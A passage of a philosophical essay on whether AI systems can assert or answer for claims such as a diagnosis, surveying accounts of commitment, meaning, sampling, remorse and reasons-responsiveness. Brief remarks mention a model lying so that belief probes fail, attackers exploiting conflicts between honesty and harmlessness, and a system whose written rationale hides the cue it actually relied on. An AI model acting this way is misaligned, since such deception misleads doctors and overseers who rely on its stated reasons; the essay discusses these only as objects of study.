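Smith's theory would serve them better. If answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, as Smith holds, then whatever can be asked to defend a claim is morally responsible for it. But someone who accepts this can no longer appeal to the consensus about machines, because the question is now whether a computer can answer for a diagnosis, and agreeing that it can't be blamed for a death doesn't settle that.

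The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that machines can't be answerable for claims. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) offers one that doesn't depend on blame. Speakers who understand that false assertions are open to criticism regulate what they say accordingly. This shows a kind of respect for the other people in the conversation, which the paper argues present language models can't show.

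Fenoglio (2026) takes a more radical view in *Asymmetric Communication*, on which to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and where a speaker who loses an entitlement bears the consequences. People confer this position on one another. It isn't an ability, so no behavioural test could show that a model has it, and a more capable model would be no closer to having it. Fenoglio argues that in conversations with language models, only people decide what counts as correct and are accountable.

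Progress in AI doesn't weaken this version, which is its main advantage over the claim about traffic lights. A law student can't sentence anyone, no matter how good the student's legal arguments are, because no one has appointed the student a judge. But the comparison also reveals a weakness, because people can ask the student for reasons and point out bad arguments before any appointment. A party can therefore lack authority and still be open to criticism. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position that present systems lack. If they could, the view describes how people currently treat these systems and sets no permanent limit on them.

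Whether models behave as if they were committed to anything is a further question. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (2026) reports that one system could talk about revising its claims but did not "cleanly own withdrawals".

### Reliability without a speaker

A thermometer doesn't assert anything, but a reading of 39.5°C is a good reason to believe that a patient has a fever. This is a problem for the argument that machines' outputs give no reason for belief because machines don't testify.

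In a footnote that Sparrow and Flenady discuss, Brandom concedes that a listener can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is there, because the squawk and red things "are reliably correlated". The same goes for a photocell and certain frequencies of light. But when a person says "That is red", listeners can use what the person said as a premise of their own, whereas with the parrot they can use only the fact that it squawked.

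In the hospital example, the system's score is one more finding, like the man's temperature. The doctor can reason that 78 out of every 100 earlier patients with this score had pneumonia, that the man resembles those patients, and that he therefore probably has it. But when a colleague says that the man has an infection, the doctor can rely on that statement directly and leave the colleague to defend it.

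Sparrow and Flenady reply that anyone who relies on a machine's record is responsible for doing so, and usually depends on what other people have said about the machine. That is correct, but the same is true of someone who works out a tree's age from its rings. That person is responsible for drawing a sound conclusion from the evidence, but hasn't taken on any duty on behalf of the tree. The claim that outputs are worthless as evidence unless someone vouches for them is therefore too strong. Sparrow and Flenady could count every reasoned use of evidence as vouching, but their conclusion would then apply to tree rings as much as to AI.

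The philosopher Ernest Sosa goes to the opposite extreme and treats human testimony as a kind of instrument reading. In his view, people believe both because both reliably indicate the truth. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, think that Sosa is wrong about both. People say many false things, so testimony in general isn't reliable, and instruments become reliable only when someone makes them so. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists used what they knew about the likely causes of the difference to adjust the instruments until the readings agreed as closely as possible.

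That history partly supports Sparrow and Flenady, since people did the work that made the readings trustworthy. But once the work is done and the results are public, a nurse can rely on a thermometer even if nobody has offered to answer for its next reading.

Freiman and Miller also quote Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated announcements "fake testimony". A traveller who learns that no human is reading out the departure times at an airport still has good reason to believe them. Fricker explains that the announcement passes on something that is known. This explanation covers flight times, which the airline's staff already know, but not a diagnosis that no one had made, or a theorem that no one had proved, before the system did.

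### A proof that nobody had understood

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a solver gives each of many items one of a fixed number of colours. Each rule links two items, and the colour of either one determines the colour the other must have. It is easy to tell whether all the rules can be satisfied at once, because the first choice forces the rest. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles in which almost none can. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no one knows a fast general method. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains more simply that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard,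 even for someone who will settle for a poor approximation.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the next day that the proof was one of 372 results in the release, and that humans seemed to have understood almost none of them so far. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. It cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without discussing why they applied. It centred on what she called "a completely new bizarre code".

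But the proof came with a version in Lean, a formal language in which a computer program can check proofs. The program checks each line and accepts it only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier lines. The result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on whether the author was a person or a machine.

So mathematicians had excellent reason to believe the conjecture before any of them could explain why it was true. This raises the question of who had vouched for the proof. Somebody could vouch for Lean, the program that checked it, but mathematicians already used Lean for proofs that people had written. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture, since a file could have the right title and the wrong definitions. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about a later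 OpenAI result. The person who makes this judgement can be asked to defend it, but it concerns the statement of the theorem, which is far shorter than the proof.

A mathematician who is challenged can therefore tell the challenger to read the statement and run the checker. That is a justification in McDowell's sense, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the model or OpenAI. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that a community of mathematicians has decided to accept Lean's results, which fits their account of how people set standards of trust. But the model's output justifies belief even though no one has taken on a duty to defend it as their own claim, so Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion is false for proofs like this one.

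The view is more plausible for other results in the same release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results in computer science and related fields, notes that some had no Lean version and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues". A reader of one of these papers must either work through the argument or rely on someone who has.

Diagnosis has no equivalent of Lean because a fact that the rationale never mentions can overturn a diagnosis, whereas no further information can overturn the conclusion of a valid proof if its premises are true. The doctor could check every sentence the system wrote about the breathless man, find each one accurate and still miss the heart failure, because the rationale left out the signs of it. A colleague who vouches for a diagnosis answers for such omissions too, so vouching is much more important in medicine than in formal mathematics.

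Even in mathematics, people want more from an author than a checked proof. Moshkovitz wanted to know how the new construction worked, and asked OpenAI's Astra model to state the properties of one component. The model gave a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper. No one was committed to that answer in Brandom's sense, but Moshkovitz could compare it with the text.

### Other accounts of machine assertion

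The argument so far has assumed that asserting something means taking responsibility for it, which is only one theory of assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative accounts of assertion, which rely on norms essential to the practice, from descriptive ones. If asserting something is just expressing a belief, for example, then whether a system can assert depends on whether it has beliefs.

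Freiman and Miller propose a middle category, quasi-testimony, for machine outputs that resemble assertions. They want philosophers to be able to discuss how people learn from such outputs without pretending that machines are people. They list four differences between machine and human assertion. Machine assertion isn't imaginative or playful, and it follows a script within a narrow context. It also fails differently, since a small error in the input can cause a large one in the output. Finally, machines lack the moral worth of human speakers.

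Language models write jokes and move freely between subjects, so the first two differences no longer hold. They still make errors that no person would make, which is a reason to check them differently. Moral worth has little to do with whether a statement is a good reason to believe something. Freiman (2024) updates the proposal in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. An output counts as "AI-testimony" if it has the content of a statement, if the system generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and if people experience it as similar to a human's statement. These conditions describe how people receive a chatbot's words, and Freiman intends them to leave aside whether the chatbot is an agent. They help classify outputs, but they don't identify anyone who must answer for an output that is wrong.

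A different challenge concerns meaning. Sparrow and Flenady hold that AI outputs, like the parrot's squawks, have no conceptual content. They note in a footnote that a 2021 book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever takes the opposite view, but leave its arguments for another occasion. Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who think facts outside a speaker's head help determine what words mean. People can use "elm" to talk about elms even if they can't tell one from a beech, because the word's history connects it to the trees. If words get their meaning this way, a system trained on human language might inherit much of it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects this kind of reply, arguing that a model lacks the necessary intentions and can't make up for them by deferring to other speakers. Yet it grants that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs.

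If Cappelen and Dever are right, "pneumonia" in the system's report means pneumonia, and the report can be true or false. That would refute the comparison with the parrot, but it wouldn't show that the system asserts anything, since a sentence can have a meaning without anyone being committed to its truth, like an example sentence in a grammar book.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, come closer to Sparrow and Flenady. They argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have trained further to give correct or well-sourced answers may meet it, but still fails the second. The parrot example runs these two requirements together. Once they are separated, the hospital system's report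 may really have the function of describing the patient, even though nobody can penalise the system for getting him wrong. How damaging this failure is depends on what counts as a sanction. Doctors can stop believing a system that has misled them, as people often do with an unreliable colleague, but the colleague minds being disbelieved, or at least has something to lose.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertion, in which a person or company asserts something through a machine. A bank that sends out automated statements is plainly telling its customers how much money they have. It is less clear whether OpenAI tells a doctor anything when ChatGPT suggests a diagnosis that no one at the company has seen. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that people can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot unless they attribute the commitments to the chatbot itself, so assigning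 them to its owner doesn't fill the responsibility gap. Philosophers must then either broaden their notion of responsibility, which the paper favors, or deny that AI systems really speak. *Chatting with Bots* offers a compromise by classing chatbots as "proto-assertors".

### The dispute over the space of reasons

Followers of Brandom disagree about what his theory implies for language models. Much of the dispute concerns the "space of reasons", the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's term for the network of claims that people justify and challenge. The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" denies that current models take part in it. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends and extends the article's argument.

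The argument depends on the difference between following a rule and behaving in a way that happens to fit it. A child learns to talk among adults who treat what she says as right or wrong and expect her to correct her mistakes. A model learns from its training which words tend to follow which. Sambrotta argues that the model's outputs may fit the rules of good inference perfectly, but the model isn't bound by those rules. Sambrotta also rejects the theory of proto-assertion, which implies that the model is partway to making assertions, like a toddler, on the grounds that it responds to a different kind of norm. Proxy assertion is rejected too, since ordinary conversations with chatbots have no identifiable person on whose behalf the chatbot speaks. Sambrotta therefore calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without the commitments.

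The description of training is too simple. Developers now also reward models for correct answers, such as code that runs or proofs that pass a checker. This pushes a model towards valid inference even where the usual next word would be wrong. Sambrotta could reply that correcting a machine isn't the same as holding it to a commitment. That's fair, but it moves the difference from the model's mechanism to how people treat the model, which is where Fenoglio puts it.

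Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to reach the opposite conclusion. Brandom describes the exchange of reasons as a game, and Marchettoni argues that any AI system able to play it belongs in the space of reasons, however complex its neural network is. On this reading, a language model has a strong claim to belong there if it defends a diagnosis, objects to the doctor's alternative and withdraws its own diagnosis when told about the ankles.

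But the game Brandom describes lasts longer than one conversation, so scorekeepers need to know that the player they are questioning today is the one who made a claim yesterday. Suppose the system withdraws its diagnosis on Monday night, then uses the same bad rationale for the next patient with swollen ankles on Tuesday. A doctor who did this would lose colleagues' trust and have to explain why they had repeated the mistake after correcting it. Unless the hospital or the developer has kept a record and connected the system to it, the Tuesday session starts without any information from Monday, and no score carries over.

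## The view that computation lacks meaning, ownership or feeling of its own

A hospital could save Monday's withdrawal and load it each morning, so that the Tuesday session has a record of it. Some philosophers think the system still couldn't answer for a diagnosis, because it lacks something no record can supply. One argument is that the system's words mean nothing to it and aren't its own claims. Another is that only a being with feelings can be responsible, and a third is that reasoning requires conscious experience. Any one of these could be right even if the others are wrong.

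### Meaning and ownership

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Only an agent that bears commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To be such an agent, a being needs intrinsic intentionality and must be capable of self-attributed action.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, lack intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action, and so lack free will in this sense.
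5. So transformers are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A commitment-bearing agent's acts express commitments that the agent can defend or disown. Unlike someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure, someone who deliberately deceives a friend has acted in this way, and the friend can blame them.

Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something. When a person sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog and has that meaning for the person thinking it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people built it and know how to read it, so its intentionality is derived. Like Babushkina, Keshet holds that a thermometer with a wrong reading is malfunctioning rather than mistaken.

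Self-attributed action means treating what one does as one's own. People who make a promise can later tell whether they have kept it and admit to breaking it. Understanding the words isn't enough to make a statement one's own. A court interpreter who says "I saw him take the knife" understands the sentence, but the claim belongs to the witness.

Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, but the same premises would also imply that a system cannot answer for a diagnosis. Someone who answers for a diagnosis has to understand it and, as Brandom would agree, be committed to it.

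### Why random output isn't choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the hospital's system has written "The most likely cause is" and only three words could come next, though a real model has many thousands of options. The network gives each word a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their total is 11.11. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature beforehand makes the probabilities more even if the temperature is above 1 and less even if it is below 1.

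| Next word | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 50.6% |
| heart | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 30.7% |
| asthma | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 18.6% |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At the ordinary temperature of 1, a number below 0.665 gives "pneumonia", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "heart", and anything higher gives "asthma". Some methods drop the unlikely words before the draw. "Top-k" sampling keeps a fixed number of words, and "nucleus" sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold such as 90%, which here would be "pneumonia" and "heart". Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, without a random draw.

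If the random draw is 0.41 on one run and 0.70 on the next, the system diagnoses pneumonia first and then a heart problem, from the same X-ray and notes. Nothing about the patient explains the difference, so there is no point in asking what reason the system had for changing its diagnosis. Keshet is right that this isn't choice. An act is free because it belongs to the agent, and a random draw doesn't make the diagnosis the system's own.

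But greedy decoding removes the randomness without settling the dispute. If anything in the system resembles weighing evidence, it happens when the network calculates the scores. Suppose someone adds the swollen ankles to the notes and the score for "heart" rises from 1 to 4. Its probability rises from 24.5% to 86.7% before the draw takes place.

Keshet therefore also needs the claim that the calculation only reflects patterns in language. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of human text from the real preceding words, not its own. Keshet says that training involves no sampling and that its objective encodes no truth conditions. This is correct for that stage, but when developers later reward correct answers, the model learns from its own sampled attempts. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out, reasoning models write out their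 working because training rewards it, and the architecture is unchanged. Such training doesn't prove that the words mean anything to the model, but it pushes the scores towards what is true as well as what people tend to write.

### Searle's room

The fourth premise rests largely on an argument that the philosopher John Searle made famous. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for which Chinese characters to pass out when certain others come in. The people outside call the incoming characters a story and questions, and the outgoing characters answers. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burnt one and storms out without paying. By following the rules, Searle can correctly answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, without knowing that the story is about food.

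The occupant of Searle's Chinese room does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He holds that any meaning a computer's symbols have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

Critics replied that the occupant is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the occupant could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally, so that the whole system would be inside one person who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Asked in English whether the man ate the hamburger, this person couldn't say, but asked in Chinese, they would produce the right answer. Searle takes this to mean that only the English-speaking side knows anything, while critics can take it to mean that one head contains two separate bodies of knowledge.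 The example doesn't settle which reading is right, because both sides already agreed that the occupant doesn't understand Chinese.

Brains are machines that think, and Searle allows that people might build another thinking machine if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He doesn't identify those powers, except to say that no program provides them by itself.

Keshet adds Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem". Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would only get from one unknown symbol to another, and Keshet thinks a model that has learned only from text is in the same position. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that language models bypass this problem without solving it, by using text that people's experience has already connected to the world.

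The hospital's system also takes in X-rays. Keshet replies that models with image input still rely too much on text and often hallucinate, but this criticism would weaken as models got better at using images. Searle's more principled reply is that a camera only sends more symbols into the room. But Keshet can't easily use both Harnad and Searle, because sensors should help if words get their meaning from contact with the world, as Harnad holds, while on Searle's view they add nothing.

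### Tokens and neurons

According to Keshet, probabilistic mappings from input to output fully characterise how language models operate, so reasons don't guide them. But a neuroscientist could in principle describe a doctor's brain just as completely, in terms of charged particles crossing membranes, cells firing and a hand writing "heart failure". The ankles wouldn't appear in that description as a reason, yet the doctor changed the diagnosis because of them. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* distinguishes tracing the mechanism behind an answer from giving reasons that would make sense of it. People give reasons without being able to trace what their neurons did.

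Keshet's own definitions support this objection. Keshet says that ordinary physical descriptions don't capture what a thought is about, but allows that such thoughts may be entirely physical. So a physical description of a brain can be complete in its own terms and still leave out meaning that is there. If so, the absence of meaning from a description of token probabilities doesn't show that the model's states have no meaning.

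There is also a scientific reason to look beyond tokens. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that models' confidence and the length of their explanations shifted systematically with the experimental conditions, and that three models differed in how they shifted. All three predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why they differed.

None of this shows that a language model has reasons, since a toaster also has a higher-level description and has no reasons. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit what transformers compute. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds no decisive argument against machine minds and would allow people to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models under certain conditions, but it is much more careful about consciousness. Whichever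 paper is right, the claim that a language model only predicts tokens doesn't settle whether it has reasons.

### Keshet's replies to objections

In an appendix, Keshet answers several objections. The first comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Chess players do this when they say that a computer wants to protect its queen. Keshet replies that a useful way of predicting behaviour doesn't make the beliefs meaningful for the system itself. But Dennett denied that even human beliefs have such intrinsic meaning, so Keshet's reply assumes without argument a distinction that Dennett rejected.

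Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so silicon could have beliefs if its states played the right roles. Keshet replies that two systems can match in input and output without both having meaningful states. That argument answers someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Keshet's only reply to them is that the right organisation isn't enough without intrinsic meaning and ownership, which restates the premise.

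The reply to compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if earlier causes determine what they do, is better. Keshet accepts their view, but says that freedom then requires responding to reasons and regarding one's actions as one's own, and that transformers do neither. Evidence could in principle count for or against this claim about transformers, but the appendix supports it mainly by saying that statistical correlations govern what the models do. This again treats a description of the mechanism as if it ruled out responding to reasons.

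Keshet also imagines a model that in one context outputs the claim that people ought to keep promises, later justifies breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. This is a better argument against ownership than any argument about sampling. But part of the problem is that the model lacks a record of its earlier output, which the hospital could supply. Within a single conversation, a current model can often recognise such a conflict and withdraw one of the claims, and behavioural tests can measure how reliably it does so. Keshet would say that the withdrawal isn't the model's own either, but that reply would mean the objection never depended on the inconsistency.

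### Remorse and punishment

Someone could grant that the system understands the word "pneumonia" and still deny that it is responsible, because it can't suffer. Sparrow (2007) makes this argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer robots*. Anyone who is morally responsible can deserve blame or praise, and therefore punishment or reward. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or give it electric shocks, but Sparrow says none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. People would also have to be able to take its suffering seriously. A victim's grieving family would not be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears needed oil or that it couldn't play chess online. If the robot were punished and then found innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it.

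Sparrow also thinks a responsible being must be capable of remorse. Recognising remorse requires distinguishing it from, say, irritation at being caught, which people do by attending to faces and tones of voice. If someone said that a machine resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse, nobody would know how to check. Sparrow and Flenady hold that no amount of behaviour by a machine could settle whether it felt remorse.

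The argument is plausible for deaths in war, although The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy. It is much less plausible for inferences, and some of Sparrow's later work helps explain why.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, compares three men who need advice. Adam, whose father is in a coma, lets an ethics app decide whether the doctors should continue treatment. Brian uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage. Charles asks a garage why his car is making a funny noise. Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish and the other two are sensible, because Adam's decision is personal and the value of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person giving it. Problems in mathematics and engineering are impersonal, so any competent person could solve them, and the adviser only has to be reliable.

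Working out whether a shadow on an X-ray is infection or fluid is more like diagnosing Charles's car than deciding for Adam's father. If the mechanic overlooks a loose belt, Charles can point to it, and the mechanic can look again and correct the diagnosis. Neither of them has to feel remorse to do this. Sparrow rightly adds that medical AI has to weigh missed illnesses against overdiagnosis, which is an ethical matter. So a recommendation to treat the man for heart failure may involve a moral judgement about risk, but inferring heart failure from his swollen ankles does not.

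Corrections differ from apologies in the same way. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, argues that chatbots' apologies are bullshit, because apologies serve to express remorse and take responsibility, and there are reasons to doubt that chatbots can do either. But "I was wrong, the ankles point to heart failure" can be a good correction without remorse. Whether the correction is the system's own depends on Keshet's argument about ownership, not on whether the system can suffer.

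### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) adds that feeling is required because moral reasons make no sense to a being without it. In philosophy, zombies are imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people and behave just like them, but have no experiences. A moral zombie could rescue someone without being glad, or betray a friend without feeling guilty. Véliz argues that it wouldn't be a moral agent. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. It has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. On this view, beings that feel nothing can't value anything, so they can't act for moral reasons. Algorithms are zombies in a limited sense, because they do only some of the things people do.

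Véliz also says that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. That was fair in 2021, but users now get language models to change their answers or decline a task by giving them reasons. The example of the foot still holds, because the zombie also does what the woman asks.

In reply to the objection that acting like a moral agent is enough to be one, Véliz worries most that people would blame algorithms and excuse their designers. Neither this worry nor Babushkina's concern about a blame vacuum is evidence about what algorithms are.

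A system may not need to feel pain to answer for a diagnosis. Perhaps only a being that has experienced pain can fully understand "You're hurting me" as a reason, but understanding "Antibiotics don't treat heart failure" doesn't seem to require that experience. Véliz grants that intelligence differs from morality in this respect, because what happens inside an AI system doesn't affect whether it delivers the expected results. Véliz thinks psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent, are unable to appreciate morality because they lack remorse and guilt. Yet if a psychopathic accountant adds up a column wrongly, a colleague can show him the mistake and expect him to fix it. This example shows that a reasoner doesn't need remorse, but since psychopaths can still feel pain, it leaves open whether a reasoner could do without feeling altogether.

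One of Véliz's claims, that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull, would also cover diagnosis. But the supporting examples concern moral motivation, and it is unclear what the accountant has to feel to see that 7 and 5 make 12.

Whether AI systems feel anything is also uncertain. Véliz finds too little evidence that they do and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims they do. Babic and Wilson argue that people can't now establish whether an AI system is conscious and probably won't be able to in the foreseeable future. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) holds that even extraordinary behaviour settles little about conscious experience. If responsibility required feeling, the safer conclusion would be that nobody knows whether an AI system qualifies.

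### Zombie reasoning

*Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning* (Lowe, 2026) applies the idea of zombies to all reasoning, moral or not. Lowe thinks reasoning requires self-awareness and an inner life. An AI system produces the kind of output a person would reach by reasoning, but it has no inner life, so it does only "zombie reasoning". If this is right, the hospital's system can't reason badly about the man with heart failure, because it doesn't reason at all.

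Lowe imagines an evil scientist who removes someone's self-awareness for five minutes and manipulates their brain into producing a neat set of conclusions. Few people would say the victim had reasoned. Lowe also mentions a leg that jerks when a doctor taps the knee, and a driver whose hands turn the wheel while the driver's attention is elsewhere.

One reader objected in a comment, with good reason, that these examples don't isolate self-awareness. The scientist also takes control of the process, so the conclusions wouldn't be the victim's own even if the victim were fully aware. The knee jerk involves no premises. The driver is a fairer test but doesn't clearly favour Lowe, because a passenger can reasonably ask "Didn't you see the sign?" when the driver absent-mindedly turns into a one-way street.

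Much human inference happens too quickly for conscious thought. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, describes a tennis player whose action is rational in the context of the game, although the player has no time to think through the premises in sequence. Smithies holds that inference needs only the right causal link between the person's representations of the premises and of the conclusion.

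Lowe could make the weaker claim that reasoners must be able to bring their premises to consciousness, even if they don't always do so. Smithies allows that something like this may be what makes a mental state belong to the person. But "consciousness" can mean access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report, rather than phenomenal consciousness, which is raw experience. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) says that its results arguably provide evidence of access consciousness in language models but don't directly address phenomenal consciousness. So a system might meet the weaker requirement without the inner life that Lowe has in mind.

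The same comment raises another problem, because if zombies are conceivable, nobody can tell from the outside who has inner experience. Yet people constantly judge, often correctly, whether someone has reasoned well, by considering what the person took into account and whether an objection changed the person's mind. Lowe could reply that people can safely assume other humans are conscious but can't assume this about software. That is a fair reason to trust outward signs less in a machine than in a colleague, but it doesn't show that inner experience contributes anything when a doctor weighs swollen ankles against a shadow on the lung.

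Lowe's practical worry is that loose talk about AI "reasoning" will confuse people about blame, since someone who reasons about whether to kill, and then kills, can be blamed for it. But as the comment points out, children can respond to reasons and are still less blameworthy than adults.

Not everyone uses the word "reasoning" as Lowe does. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) quotes a list of distinctions on which an AI system could be capable of reasoning without having conscious experience. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, hold that simulated reasoning is reasoning. Searle would answer that nobody gets wet in a simulated rainstorm. But a game of chess between two computers is still a game of chess, and it is hard to say whether reasoning is more like rain or chess.

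*Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2026) uses "zombie" for a different defect, behaving outwardly like a reasoner without a valid reasoning process inside. Suppose the hospital's system recommended antibiotics because of a label that one ward prints on its X-rays, but its written rationale cited a shadow low in the right lung. The system would be a zombie in this sense even if it had a rich inner life, and a doctor who criticised the rationale would be criticising something that played no part in the recommendation.

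## The view that an AI system could qualify as a responsible reasoner

A hospital could test whether the ward's label influenced the recommendation by covering the label, leaving the rest of the X-ray unchanged and checking whether the system still recommended antibiotics. Some philosophers think that tests like this could show that a system is fit to answer for its conclusions. They think this fitness depends on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to change one's judgement or conduct because of them, and they see nothing that would prevent a machine from having it.

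Other writers think responsibility is a status that societies confer, much as they let companies sign contracts. On this view, societies could confer some responsibility on AI systems, and these writers doubt that anyone would first have to find out what the systems are really like.

### Dennett, Floridi and Sanders

The idea of judging a mind by what it does owes much to Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", which includes a good chess computer.

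In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), Dennett discusses the computer that kills members of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He holds that moral responsibility requires higher-order intentionality, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, showed little of it. To manage anything much larger than a chess game, Deep Blue would have needed extra layers of control to detect oversights, dead ends and inefficient habits of thought.

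*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) separates moral agency from responsibility. It defines an agent as anything that responds to its surroundings, can change without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it changes. Whether something counts as an agent depends on which of its features an observer chooses to consider. An agent is good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on those features, and evil if any action violates it. These definitions do not require free will or mental states. A program can therefore be "accountable" as the source of a wrong without being responsible for it. Accountability in this sense is much weaker than being open to blame or sanction. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

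Floridi and Sanders's account covers loan software that rejects sound applications, but an applicant can't use the account to find out whether the software can be asked why it rejected theirs. Finding that out requires a way to tell whether a system is committed to getting its answers right.

### Commitment and compliance

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes that AI systems can be accountable if they are committed strongly enough to the norms that matter for their work. These may be moral norms, norms of rationality or mere conventions such as traffic rules. Fleig-Goldstein argues that behaving as the norms require, which is what developers mostly aim for, is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility.

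Conforming to a norm can't be necessary for being committed to it, because people are accountable for violating a norm only when they have failed to conform to it. For example, someone can admit to doing too little about climate change and still be committed to doing more. Fleig-Goldstein follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who thinks that a committed person must be ready to criticise themselves for falling short, or at least to accept criticism from others, and to try to do better.

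Conforming to norms isn't enough, because the behaviour also has to come from the agent in the right way. Training can give a model surface habits, such as refusing certain requests or repeating safety phrases. A model with only these habits can't work out what to do when two norms conflict, so an attacker can exploit the tension between, say, honesty and harmlessness. To take a simpler case, nobody would say that a program that labelled every patient "pneumonia" cared about being right, even if it might nearly always be right during a bad winter.

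Commitment and compliance can therefore come apart, which gives four combinations:

| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed to the norm** | A moral agent who deserves praise | Morally accountable and, at first sight, blameworthy |
| **Not committed to it** | Merely conforms and deserves no praise | Incompetent, and not morally accountable |

The right-hand column resembles Babushkina's distinction between mistakes and errors. Missing the man's heart failure is something like a mistake if the hospital's system is committed to correct diagnosis, and only an error if it isn't. Babushkina puts AI systems in the bottom row because they are tools, whereas Fleig-Goldstein wants to find out by experiment where each one belongs.

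One way to tell whether an AI system is committed to a claim would be to look inside the system. Researchers have built "probes" to detect from a model's internal activity whether it takes a sentence to be true. Fleig-Goldstein cites evidence that these fail to generalise even across changes as basic as adding "not". Another proposal measures a model's confidence in a sentence by how likely the model is to agree with it. This works only if the model always reports what it believes, so it can't account for a model that lies. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that reading beliefs from a model's internals will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. The evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, so this forecast may be too pessimistic, but a test of behaviour would be useful either way.

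However, testing for dispositions isn't enough. A person may be disposed to become a compulsive social media user without thinking they ought to be one. Fleig-Goldstein takes this to show that commitments aren't dispositions, or even dispositions to acquire dispositions.

### Doing the best one can

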